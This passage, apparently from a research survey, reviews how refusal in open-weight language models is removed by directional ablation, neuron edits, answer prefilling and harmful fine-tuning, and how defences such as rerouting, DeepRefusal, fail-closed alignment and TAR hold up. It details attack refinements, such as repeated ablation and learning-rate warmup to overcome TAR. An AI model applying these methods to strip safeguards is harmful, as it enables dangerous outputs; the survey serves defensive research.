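This is directional ablation followed by steering. The direction comes from the difference between the locked and unlocked states, and c is the average component in the unlocked state. The researchers applied the edit at up to five layers and measured

recovery = (accuracy after the edit − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy)

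If a model scores 10% when locked, 90% when unlocked and 50% after the edit, the recovery is 0.4/0.8, or 50%.

The edit recovered 99% of the hidden ability on an ordinary password-locked model, but −11% on a model with rerouting added to the lock, meaning that accuracy fell slightly below the locked level. Even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% on the rerouted model. The password still restored nearly full accuracy, so the ability was still there. Removing the rerouting adapter turned the model back into an ordinary locked one.

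Le and colleagues then tried a more flexible edit, a learned linear transformation at each layer. It brought the activations close to their unlocked values, and almost exactly to the right value along v, but recovered at most 2%. They attribute this to rerouting acting again in later layers, so a correction at one point doesn't last. Switching off the adapter only in the layers after an edit would test this directly.

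A rerouted model that another group had released gave a less clear result. The edit appeared to recover 89% of the hidden ability when the researchers looked only at the model's choice of answer. But much of the text the model generated was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they required coherent output. That is well below the 99% recovered on the ordinary lock, but the model did not fully resist the edit.

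Le and colleagues contrast their fixed edits with attacks that choose a new perturbation for each input. Schwinn and Geisler's attack does this, but Bailey and colleagues succeeded with the same 16 vectors for every request. Le and colleagues also optimised a single set of input vectors for all their questions, and it recovered almost nothing. So whether the perturbation varies between prompts can't fully explain which attacks work. The outcome may depend more on what the attacker optimises for, or on the difference between multiple-choice questions and harmful requests.

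### Removing refusal directions from rerouted models

Muhamed and colleagues tested directional ablation on rerouted models to compare them with their own defence. They computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer of the defended model and removed it. For Llama-3 8B, they used the version Zou and colleagues released. They trained the other five rerouted models themselves, trying a few settings for each.

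| Model | Original, plain request | Original, direction removed | Rerouted, plain request | Rerouted, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 3.8% | 85.1% | 11.3% | 1.1% |
| GLM-4 9B | 26.1% | 87.0% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 86.3% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 66.5% | 1.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5% | 90.7% | 10.7% | 77.6% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 27.0% | 84.9% | 50.3% | 0.0% |

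Rerouting clearly protected Llama-3 and GLM-4, partially protected Mistral, and did little for Gemma 2 or Qwen3. The 0% for Yi-1.5 is misleading because an attacker would do better without the ablation. The rerouted model answered half of all plain requests, more than the original did.

The failures may partly reflect poor training settings. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival defence in *INSEP*, rerouted eight models with the method's default settings. Removing the refusal direction from the rerouted Qwen2.5 7B produced almost the same average harm score as removing it from the original model (0.797 against 0.801, on a scale from 0 to 1). They also gave each model an overall score, from 0 to 1, combining low harm across five attacks with reply quality and general knowledge. Default rerouting raised this score substantially in only two of the eight models. But when they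 tried 100 settings on Qwen2.5 7B, the best scored 0.763, compared with 0.471 for the original model. Choosing the best of 100 somewhat overstates the method's benefit, but the gain is large enough to suggest that rerouting needs careful tuning for each model.

A low attack success rate can also come with less usable output. Brugere and colleagues' rerouted Mistral 7B had an average harm score of 0.011 across the five attacks, but only 62% of its replies were coherent. Rerouting is supposed to make replies to harmful requests incoherent, so this is a defect only to the extent that replies to ordinary requests also became less coherent.

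Attackers do better when they remove more than one direction. Muhamed and colleagues repeated their ablation on the rerouted Llama-3 8B for up to eight rounds, each time recomputing the difference in means on the edited model and removing the new direction along with the earlier ones. The attack success rate peaked at 75%. After the eighth round, the model's MT-Bench score had fallen from 7.73 to 5.90, so it was worse at conversation but still usable. An automated tool that searches for effective weight edits reached a 24% success rate on the same model, compared with 88.7% on the original.

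Piras and colleagues removed up to seven directions from each of eight models, including a rerouted Mistral 7B. According to Brugere and colleagues, that model's defence survived the removal of one direction but not of several. A test that removes only a single direction, computed once, therefore seems to underestimate what an attacker can do to a rerouted model, even more than it does for some ordinary models.

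### Which attack budgets does rerouting resist?

The best-supported claim is that rerouting can resist the removal of one direction per layer, when the attacker computes each direction once and applies the same edit to every prompt. This holds for Llama-3 8B and probably GLM-4 9B, but not for every model. Like any directional ablation, this attack already changes a very large number of activations. Llama-3 8B did not resist repeated ablation with up to eight directions per layer, or 16 input vectors of unlimited size. These attacks succeeded because the attacker could adapt the perturbation, not because they could change more activations.

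No published test seems to have limited the number of coordinates or neurons that an attacker may change in a rerouted model. The training objective gives no guarantee about such sparse perturbations either. If h′ is at right angles to h, the distance between them is

‖h − h′‖₂ = √(‖h‖₂² + ‖h′‖₂²)

This distance is at least the length of h, so restoring the original state at that layer and token always takes a large change in L2, but it might take only a small one in L0. For example, if h = (3, 4), the vector h′ = (3, −2.25) is also at right angles to h and gives a rerouting loss of zero, but it differs from h in only one coordinate. Real training probably changes many coordinates, though the loss doesn't require it.

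An attacker may not need to restore the original state. The implicit detector that triggers rerouting might depend on a few neurons, and holding those at their values for harmless text could let a harmful answer through. The edits that suppressed refusal in undefended models, such as Cheng and colleagues' nine coordinates or Kazemi and colleagues' single neuron, would probably work less well on a successfully rerouted model, because the harmful answer would still trigger rerouting. To find out whether other edits would work, researchers would have to search the rerouted model for influential neurons, since retesting only those that controlled refusal in the original model could miss new ones. They would also have to check that the resulting answers are coherent.

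## Can training spread refusal so that no small part decides it?

Several training methods can make a model keep refusing after an attacker removes its original refusal direction. It is less clear whether these methods spread refusal over more of the model or move it to a place the usual attack doesn't target. An attacker who estimates a new direction on the defended model often does much better than one who reuses the old direction. Attacks on a few neurons are a separate threat, and hardly anyone has tested these defences against them.

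### Why refusal becomes narrow

Safety training data often pairs thousands of different harmful requests with refusals that all begin the same way. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) linked this repetition to narrow refusal in OLMo 2 1B, a chat model with 1 billion parameters.

The argument starts from the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to an activation vector would raise the training loss fastest. For the first token of a refusal, the gradient at the last layer is

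g = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …) − w_r

Here w_k is the model's output vector for token k, p_k is the probability it gives that token, and r is the token in the training example. Training moves the activations against the gradient, so it moves them towards w_r. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes the activations towards the same vector, whatever the request was about, while refusals with different openings push them towards different vectors.

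Training changes weights rather than activations, so Labunets also took single training steps and measured how the activations moved. In a middle layer, steps towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random words moved them the opposite way. The main axis of these changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. The first token of the training refusals therefore seems to only partly explain where the refusal direction points.

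Labunets measured how concentrated a set of vectors is by its stable rank. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If the squared singular values are 100, 1, 1 and 1, the rows span four dimensions but the stable rank is 1.03, whereas four equal values give a stable rank of 4. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1.1 if 90% of refusals open with the same token and 16 if 16 openings are equally common.

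To measure refusal itself, Labunets subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from the activations for each of 60 harmful ones. The resulting vectors had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. The method partly explains the low value, because a large shift shared by all harmful prompts pushes the stable rank towards 1 even if the prompts also differ from one another in many dimensions.

Labunets tested whether varied openings help spread refusal by fine-tuning copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. The experiment compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the time. Copies with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing the difference-in-means direction reduced their refusals by less.

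This is good evidence that repetition contributes to narrow refusal, but it comes from one small model and an attack that removes a single direction. Labunets did not test attacks that remove several directions, and doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence. Stable rank stays the same when the axes rotate, so a higher value does not show that refusal depends on more coordinates.

### Longer refusals

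One way to vary the openings is to change what a refusal contains. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 5,711 ordinary answers and 4,289 extended refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. "Abliteration" is a common name for removing the refusal direction by editing a model's weights.

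The researchers then estimated new refusal directions on the retrained models and removed whichever one reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. After this attack, the original models refused 14–21% of 550 harmful questions, while the retrained models refused 91–97%. The attack also lowered the MMLU scores of two retrained models by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for their original versions.

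Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the attack looks for the refusal direction in the wrong place. It estimates the direction from the prompt, but the retrained model writes an overview before it refuses, so the refusal may be determined partway through the reply. Researchers could test this by estimating a direction at the end of the overview, much as Yamaguchi and colleagues took one from a reasoning model's chain of thought. The judge also labelled replies only as safe or unsafe, so it would have counted a harmless overview as a refusal even if no refusal followed.

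### Training with perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training exposes a model to worst-case changes in its activations. At each training step, an inner search looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage, and the weights then change so that the model behaves well despite it:

minimise over the weights: the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, of loss(h + δ)

The limit ε restricts the length of δ but not the number of coordinates it changes. The inner search takes a lot of compute. Coalson and Hong list 11 forward and 11 backward passes for each weight update, compared with one of each for ordinary fine-tuning.

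Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that the training made refusal more concentrated in Llama-2 7B, even though the perturbation can point in any direction. They paired harmful instructions with harmless ones and identified the main directions along which the activations differed. The first two directions accounted for 74% of the variation after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model.

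Refusal was also no harder to remove from the latent-trained model than from the original. When the researchers ablated a direction estimated on each model, the latent-trained model refused 17% of harmful requests and the original refused 20%, a difference that could be chance. A third model, trained with perturbations to its input vectors instead, refused 38%. Ablating the latent-trained model's direction reduced refusal the most in all three models, which suggests that the training had made refusal easier to locate.

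Abbas and colleagues perturbed only one early layer during latent adversarial training, and results for other versions of the method vary widely. Coalson and Hong tested a version whose perturbations specifically encourage harmful answers. When they removed a difference-in-means direction from models trained this way, the attack success rate was 0% in Gemma 2 9B, 7% in Llama-2 7B, 52% in Llama-3 8B and 57% in Gemma 2 2B. Latent adversarial training may protect some models, but it doesn't reliably make refusal higher-dimensional.

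Gu and colleagues tried a related method that adds perturbations at vulnerable layers and trains the model to still give its original safe reply. Their attack's success rate fell across the whole model, not just at the layers they had trained. But the most vulnerable layer moved, by five layers in one Qwen2.5 7B experiment, and they warn that such training may become a game of "whack-a-mole".

### Training without the refusal direction

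A more targeted approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes one such method, ReFAT, which recomputes the direction every four training steps from 32 sampled instructions to keep it current as the model changes.

DeepRefusal uses a fixed direction but removes it at random places. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, applied

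h′ = h − Q M (r·h)r

where r has length 1, Q is 1 if the method selects the layer and 0 otherwise, and M does the same for each token. Each is 1 with probability 0.5, so a given activation vector loses its component along r about a quarter of the time. The model can't count on the component being present, and has to rebuild the refusal from whatever remains. Some training examples also begin with 20–25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model must switch to refusing.

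The defense depends heavily on the training probability. In Llama-3 8B, an attacker who removed a direction estimated on the defended model succeeded 74% of the time at a probability of 0.3, but only 3% at 0.5. At a probability of 1, the success rate fell to zero, but the model refused 50% of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, compared with 29% at 0.5.

The main results show why the attacker should estimate a new direction on the defended model. The table gives success rates after removing either that direction or the original model's.

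| Model | Undefended | DeepRefusal, original direction | DeepRefusal, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 92.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 90.4% | 0.0% | 36.9% |

Llama-2 7B appeared completely protected until the attacker searched for the refusal direction again. On Llama-3 8B, Xie and colleagues also tried three other ways of constructing a direction, including the orthogonal and independent directions from research on concept cones. None of the three succeeded more than 1.3% of the time.

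Coalson and Hong got quite different results for DeepRefusal. Removing a difference-in-means direction succeeded 16% of the time in Llama-3 8B and 1% in Llama-2 7B. The two papers used different test prompts and possibly different copies of the trained models, so DeepRefusal's protection may vary a lot between training runs.

It is also unclear whether a fixed or an updated direction is better for training. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, the new-direction attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3 8B. But the resulting model also failed badly when an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer, so the training may have gone wrong. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

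A third method, abliteration-resistant tuning, simulates the attack at every layer and trains the model against it at the layer where it does the most harm. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that the method reduced the attack success rate from 93% to 49%. The paper presents it as a first attempt that developers can combine with other safeguards.

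### Removing every direction found so far

Training a model to refuse without one direction may just lead it to depend on another. Fail-closed alignment, the defence that Coalson and Hong propose, repeats the process and keeps all the earlier directions switched off. The aim is a model that refuses if any one of several signals is strong, instead of one that needs them all. Each round has three steps:

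1. Find a direction whose removal suppresses refusal in the current model, using Wollschläger and colleagues' optimisation method.
2. Build an operator that removes this direction and all earlier ones from every activation vector.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests while the operator is active.

The operator is

h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions found so far. Subtracting the directions one after another would not be enough if they overlap. Take h = (3, 1, 2) with r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Ablating r₁ gives (0, 1, 2), and then ablating r₂ gives (−0.48, 0.64, 2), which has a component along r₁ again. The operator instead removes the whole plane that the two directions span and leaves (0, 0, 2).

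The fine-tuning combines two losses:

safety loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t), with the operator active

utility loss = Σ KL(original model ‖ new model), with the operator off

The safety loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of a refusal to a harmful request. The utility loss measures how far the new model's token probabilities on harmless prompts differ from the original model's, which discourages the new model from refusing everything. Coalson and Hong weighted the two losses equally and ran ten rounds, using 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts. They took the target replies from the original model so that the new refusals would resemble its existing ones.

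Fail-closed alignment reduced the average attack success rate from 28.4% to 1.6% across five models and six kinds of text jailbreak. The average was 3.3% with DeepRefusal and 2.1% with latent adversarial training, though the difference between latent adversarial training and fail-closed alignment was small enough to be chance. Fail-closed alignment did worst against scrambled wording in Gemma 2 9B, where 21.5% of attacks succeeded.

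The method also avoided much of the excessive refusal caused by other defences. The trained models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 95% for the original models and 71–78% for the other defences. The 88.5% averages results on ordinary instructions and on harmless prompts that look dangerous. On the dangerous-looking prompts alone, compliance fell from 92% to 80% after training, and Llama-2 7B answered only 46%. The test used 50 of these prompts from XSTest, which also supplied 200 of the training prompts, so compliance may be lower on similar prompts from other sources.

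### Are the new directions really backups?

Coalson and Hong tested redundancy by removing the learned directions together. In Llama-3 8B, removing all ten raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. They also trained a comparison model with only the newest direction switched off in each round. The attack success rate on that model rose steadily to 97% as they removed its directions. Both models had learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but only the first still refused most harmful requests without them.

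Adding the directions had less uniform effects. Five of the ten made Llama-3 8B refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts, and three made it refuse more than 90%. The last five directions were barely active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model nonlinear mechanisms that no single direction captures. If so, refusal has spread beyond the known directions to mechanisms that nobody has identified.

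The ten-direction test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because the last round of training taught the model to refuse with those same directions removed. In a separate test, Coalson and Hong removed single directions that they appear to have estimated on each finished model. They tried a difference in means and an optimised direction, and the table gives the success rate for the more effective of the two. "Extra refusal training" adds examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, and "input perturbation" trains the model against worst-case changes to its input vectors.

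| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67% | 93% | 93% | 60% |
| Extra refusal training | 7% | 16% | 5% | 43% |
| Input perturbation | 4% | 14% | 1% | 25% |
| Latent adversarial training | 7% | 52% | 57% | 1% |
| DeepRefusal | 3% | 38% | 22% | 9% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 2% | 17% | 2% | 0% |

Attacks on the fail-closed Llama-3 8B succeeded 17% of the time when they removed one newly optimised direction, and 1% of the time when they removed all ten old ones. The model has backups for the directions removed during training, but it still depends partly on a new one. The natural next test would be the repeated ablation that Muhamed and colleagues used against a rerouted version of this model, which Coalson and Hong do not appear to have tried.

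In Llama-3 8B, two simpler defences kept refusal about as robust as fail-closed alignment did, even though neither removes a refusal direction during training. They did this partly by refusing far more often. They answered only 26% and 18% of the harmless prompts that look dangerous, compared with 92% for the fail-closed model. The clearest advantage of fail-closed alignment in this model is therefore that it kept refusal robust while still answering most of these harmless prompts.

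Redundant directions also don't protect against every way of bypassing refusal. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the fail-closed Llama-3 8B continued it 84–88% of the time. The same attack succeeded no more than 5.5% of the time on three of the other four models. The ten directions may help the model refuse at the start of a reply but not partway through.

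### Hiding the direction

Brugere and colleagues argue that all of these defences leave the attacker something to work with, because harmful and harmless requests still produce clearly different activations. Their own method, INSEP, tries to remove that difference along the direction an attacker would estimate. It measures separability as

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average components of harmful and harmless prompts along the difference-in-means direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If the averages are 4 and 0 and both variances are 1, d is 8. If the averages become 1 and 0 and the variances stay the same, d falls to 0.5. At each step, the method picks the prompts that are easiest to separate and trains the model to reduce d, while other loss terms preserve the model's refusals and ordinary answers.

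INSEP had the best average overall score among seven defences across eight models, including when the attacker used prompts unlike those in training. This doesn't show that refusal has no narrow weak point, because the model must still distinguish harmful requests somehow to refuse them selectively. The benchmark used four kinds of direction-removal attack and one that supplies the start of the model's answer. None of them optimises a direction by gradient descent, the method that worked best against the fail-closed Llama-3 8B.

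### A defence that one direction can undo

Activation consistency training shows that a model can resist strong text attacks while its defence remains low-dimensional. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, paired plain harmful requests with disguised versions of them. They trained the model to treat both alike by minimising

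loss = Σ ‖h_new(disguised request) − h_original(plain request)‖²

The sum covers every layer and the last few tokens that both prompts share, usually about six template tokens just before the model starts to reason.

The training used about 100 such pairs per model and worked well against text-based attacks. Existing jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of five reasoning models. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the undefended models but close to 0% on three of the defended ones. The defended models often refused even when the researchers replaced their reasoning with a chain of thought that included a decision to comply.

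Shah and colleagues then averaged the difference between the defended and original models' activations to get one direction per layer. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting these directions strongly enough made the defended model comply with most jailbreaks again. Adding them to the original model made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, but at the same strength it also wrongly refused about 21% of benign prompts. Adding or subtracting them weakly had little effect.

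This result is unsurprising because the loss trains the model to reproduce the activations that a plain harmful request causes in the original model. The model therefore reuses the existing refusal mechanism, and the loss does not reward building backups. The defence stops disguises from weakening refusal, which is useful for a hosted model that accepts only text. Shah and colleagues do not claim that it resists attackers with full access to the model, and the attack they describe also needs the original model for comparison.

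### Which attacks have researchers tested?

Most of these defences have been tested against an attacker who estimates a new direction, though some tests were stronger than others. The table summarises the results.

| Defence | New direction estimated on the defended model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extended refusals | Yes | 3–9% of harmful questions not refused |
| Latent adversarial training | Yes | 0–91% success, depending on the model and study |
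| ReFAT | Yes, in Brugere and colleagues' benchmark | Overall score below INSEP's on average |
| DeepRefusal | Yes | 0–38% success |
| Fail-closed alignment | Yes, apparently one at a time | 0–17% success |
| Activation consistency training | Yes, by comparison with the original model | Most jailbreaks worked again in Qwen3-8B |

Brugere and colleagues state that earlier papers tested each defence against at most one attack of this kind. That seems too harsh on DeepRefusal, since Xie and colleagues tried several constructions. The broader complaint is fair, because a defence can withstand one method of estimating a direction and fail against another.

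Fail-closed alignment seems to be the only approach tested below the level of directions. Coalson and Hong used Wei and colleagues' procedure for removing the weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers. They tried many thresholds and recorded how much general accuracy the attacker had to give up.

The attack succeeded at least 85% of the time on three of the four original models, with an accuracy loss of under 8%. On the fail-closed versions, its success rate did not exceed 85% for any model until the accuracy loss reached about 19%. Llama-3 8B was the most robust original model, with 88% attack success at a 13% loss, while its fail-closed version had only 78% at a loss of nearly 25%. The attack can still work on fail-closed models, but it does much more damage to their usefulness. The researchers measured success by phrase-matching, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

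This test removes weights and doesn't restrict the attacker to changing only a few. It therefore doesn't show whether the model would resist Kazemi and colleagues' attack on a single neuron. Training with directions removed also never exposes the model to a neuron forced to an extreme value.

Redundant directions can still depend on the same coordinates. The directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) are orthogonal, and a model could use either one alone to refuse. But both use only the first two coordinates, so zeroing those two removes both signals. Even mechanisms that share no coordinates would give limited protection. If training gave Llama 3.2 3B ten separate mechanisms, each with nine influential coordinates like those that Cheng and colleagues found, an attacker would have to change 90 coordinates, which is still less than 3% of the total.

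## Does tamper-resistant training protect refusals in open-weight models?

Tamper-resistant training is meant to withstand fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, whereas the defences discussed so far target changes to activations. Later tests suggest it delays fine-tuning attacks more often than it stops them. Removing a refusal direction, which needs no fine-tuning, also gets past most defences of this kind, though the measured success rate depends heavily on who judges the replies.

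### Why an activation edit is also a weight edit

Arditi and colleagues showed how to build directional ablation into a model's weights by editing them so that no block's output has a component along the chosen direction. The edit doesn't exactly reproduce directional ablation in models that rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. For example, if the chosen direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the output (0.8, −0.6, 0) has no component along r, but doubling its first coordinate gives (1.6, −0.6, 0), which has a component of 0.48. Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that recent Gemma and OLMo models rescale in this way. The same edit can therefore be weaker on them even if they represent refusal the same way other models do.

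### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model that already has a safeguard and runs one training loop inside another:

- The inner loop plays the attacker. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps.
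- The outer loop checks how unsafe the attacked copy has become, then changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.

The outer loop minimises

λ₁ × average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ for the importance of each term. For refusals, L_safety is low when the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to answer. L_retain keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text accurate and its residual stream close to the original. Calculating exactly how a change to θ would affect all 64 steps takes a lot of computation, so the method computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack always shifted the weights by the same amount.

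As a simplified example of tamper-resistant training, suppose a model refuses while a score is above 0, and each step of harmful fine-tuning lowers the score by 0.05. If ordinary safety training leaves the score at 2, an attacker needs 40 steps to stop the refusals. A simulated attack of 64 steps lowers the score by 3.2, so the outer loop has to raise the starting score above 3.2. A model that starts at 4 still refuses after the simulated attack, but stops refusing after 80 steps. Real training can also make each step less effective, which might make the protection last longer, but it still optimises only against the kinds and lengths of attack that the developer simulates.

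Tamirisa and colleagues reported their best results for restricting knowledge rather than for refusals. They trained Llama-3 8B to do badly on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for expertise in biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The table shows its accuracy; guessing would score 25%. The last column is its average accuracy across 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
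|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The cost was a loss of 10.6 percentage points, on average, on questions about other subjects.

The version of TAR for refusals gave much less protection. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it, and TAR lowered the model's score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3. The same attacks raised the success rate to 84.8% on a Llama-3 8B model trained with representation rerouting, so that method gave no protection against fine-tuning in this test.

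### Representation noising

Representation noising (RepNoise) trains a model without simulating an attacker. It makes the model's internal states on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer, while keeping its usual states on ordinary text. The reasoning is that fine-tuning builds on information already in the harmful states, so removing it should leave an attacker little to recover. Rerouting is less strict because it only requires harmful states to point away from their original direction.

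According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), RepNoise's developers reported that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They assumed an attacker who only fine-tunes, and did not consider other edits to the weights, such as pruning. Tamirisa and colleagues made the same assumption.

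There is little reason to expect a defence that resists fine-tuning to also resist direction removal, or the reverse. Brugere and colleagues ran both attacks on defended versions of Llama-3.2 1B. A short run of harmful fine-tuning did not distinguish the defences, but under the most damaging direction-removal attack their scores spanned a range of 0.83 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. The researchers warn that a defence that passes their direction-removal tests may still fail against fine-tuning.

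### How durable are the defences against fine-tuning?

Qi and colleagues reran the original tests on the released TAR and RepNoise models and found that very small changes to the attack overturned the results. They tested only the version of TAR meant to restrict knowledge, because TAR's reported effect on refusals was marginal.

The smallest change was to shuffle the fine-tuning data and repeat each attack with five random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported biosecurity accuracy near the level of guessing for two of these attacks and about 45% for the third. With shuffling, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for all three. At two of the three learning rates tested on RepNoise, the best run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The originally reported figures were not wrong, since they fell within the range of the new runs. But the worst result for the defender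 matters more than the average, because an attacker can keep the best of several attempts.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found similar instability when comparing RepNoise with a rival method. Across three seeds, RepNoise's harmful score after one attack was 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2, while the rival's stayed between 32.9 and 34.3. RepNoise looked far safer on the first seed, but the rival did better on the other two.

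Qi and colleagues also investigated why some attacks on TAR failed. In the first few steps of fine-tuning, the gradients were enormous, and the resulting updates probably damaged the model. Raising the learning rate more gradually avoided this, and the attack then worked consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues had a related problem during development. When they trained the model simply to maximise the attacker's loss, the loss exploded for the first few steps and stayed low afterwards. They switched to an objective that kept working throughout the simulated attack, but some of the released model's resistance evidently still came from instability at the start of fine-tuning.

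Neither TAR nor RepNoise seems to have removed the information it targeted. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text that it was supposed to retain largely restored its accuracy on weapons-related questions. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. With an early release of TAR, putting the questions in the model's normal chat format raised its accuracy from about 25% to over 45% without any fine-tuning. A later release fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

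An attacker can also train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six other defences to four models and continued the same harmful fine-tuning for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1. In Llama-3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528. One defence kept harmfulness from rising above 0.07 on one model, Zephyr 7B, but it had already reduced that model's accuracy on general tests to 43% before the attack, against 66% for the undefended version. Each run used a single seed, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 72.

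### A common test for 21 models

Developers tend to choose their own attacks, judges and training budgets, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They kept the setting that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, by more than 10%. Without this limit, the search can select fine-tuning that badly damages a model's abilities. One version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro this way.

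At least one attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale. The models included five defended versions of Llama-3 8B, released by the developers of each defence. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR themselves, it lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3 8B but did not lower it on two other models.

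The defences looked better against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning TAR's settings lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3 8B, and tuning another defence, Booster, lowered it from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Such defences might therefore help when people damage a model's safeguards by accident, for example by fine-tuning it on data with a few bad examples. Harmfulness after the full-strength version of the same attack was at least 0.82, whatever the settings.

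Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. The other optimises vectors inside the model while it runs, and its effect was comparatively mild on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the attacks uses direction removal, even though one of the defended models, ReFAT, was designed to withstand it. The benchmark therefore provides strong evidence about fine-tuning but almost none about small edits to activations.

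### Direction removal against fine-tuning defences

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tests defended versions of Llama-3.1 8B against two attacks, fine-tuning and the removal of a refusal direction. The table gives attack success rates on harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. The last two rows use the paper's own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning, which trains the model to resist this removal.

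| Defence | After fine-tuning | After direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% |
| Vaccine | 57% | 79% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| Abliteration-resistant tuning | 77% | 65% |
| TAR with abliteration-resistant tuning | 43% | 67% |

Direction removal succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on models defended only against fine-tuning. Abliteration-resistant tuning reduced the success of direction removal by 34 percentage points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both attacks.

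SEAM shows most clearly why a defence against fine-tuning can fail to stop this attack. It trains the model so that the gradient for harmful text points against the gradient for ordinary text. Fine-tuning the model to be more harmful should then make it worse at everything else. Removing a direction involves no gradient steps, so it doesn't cause this damage. It may also bypass any protection that TAR gets from unstable gradients.

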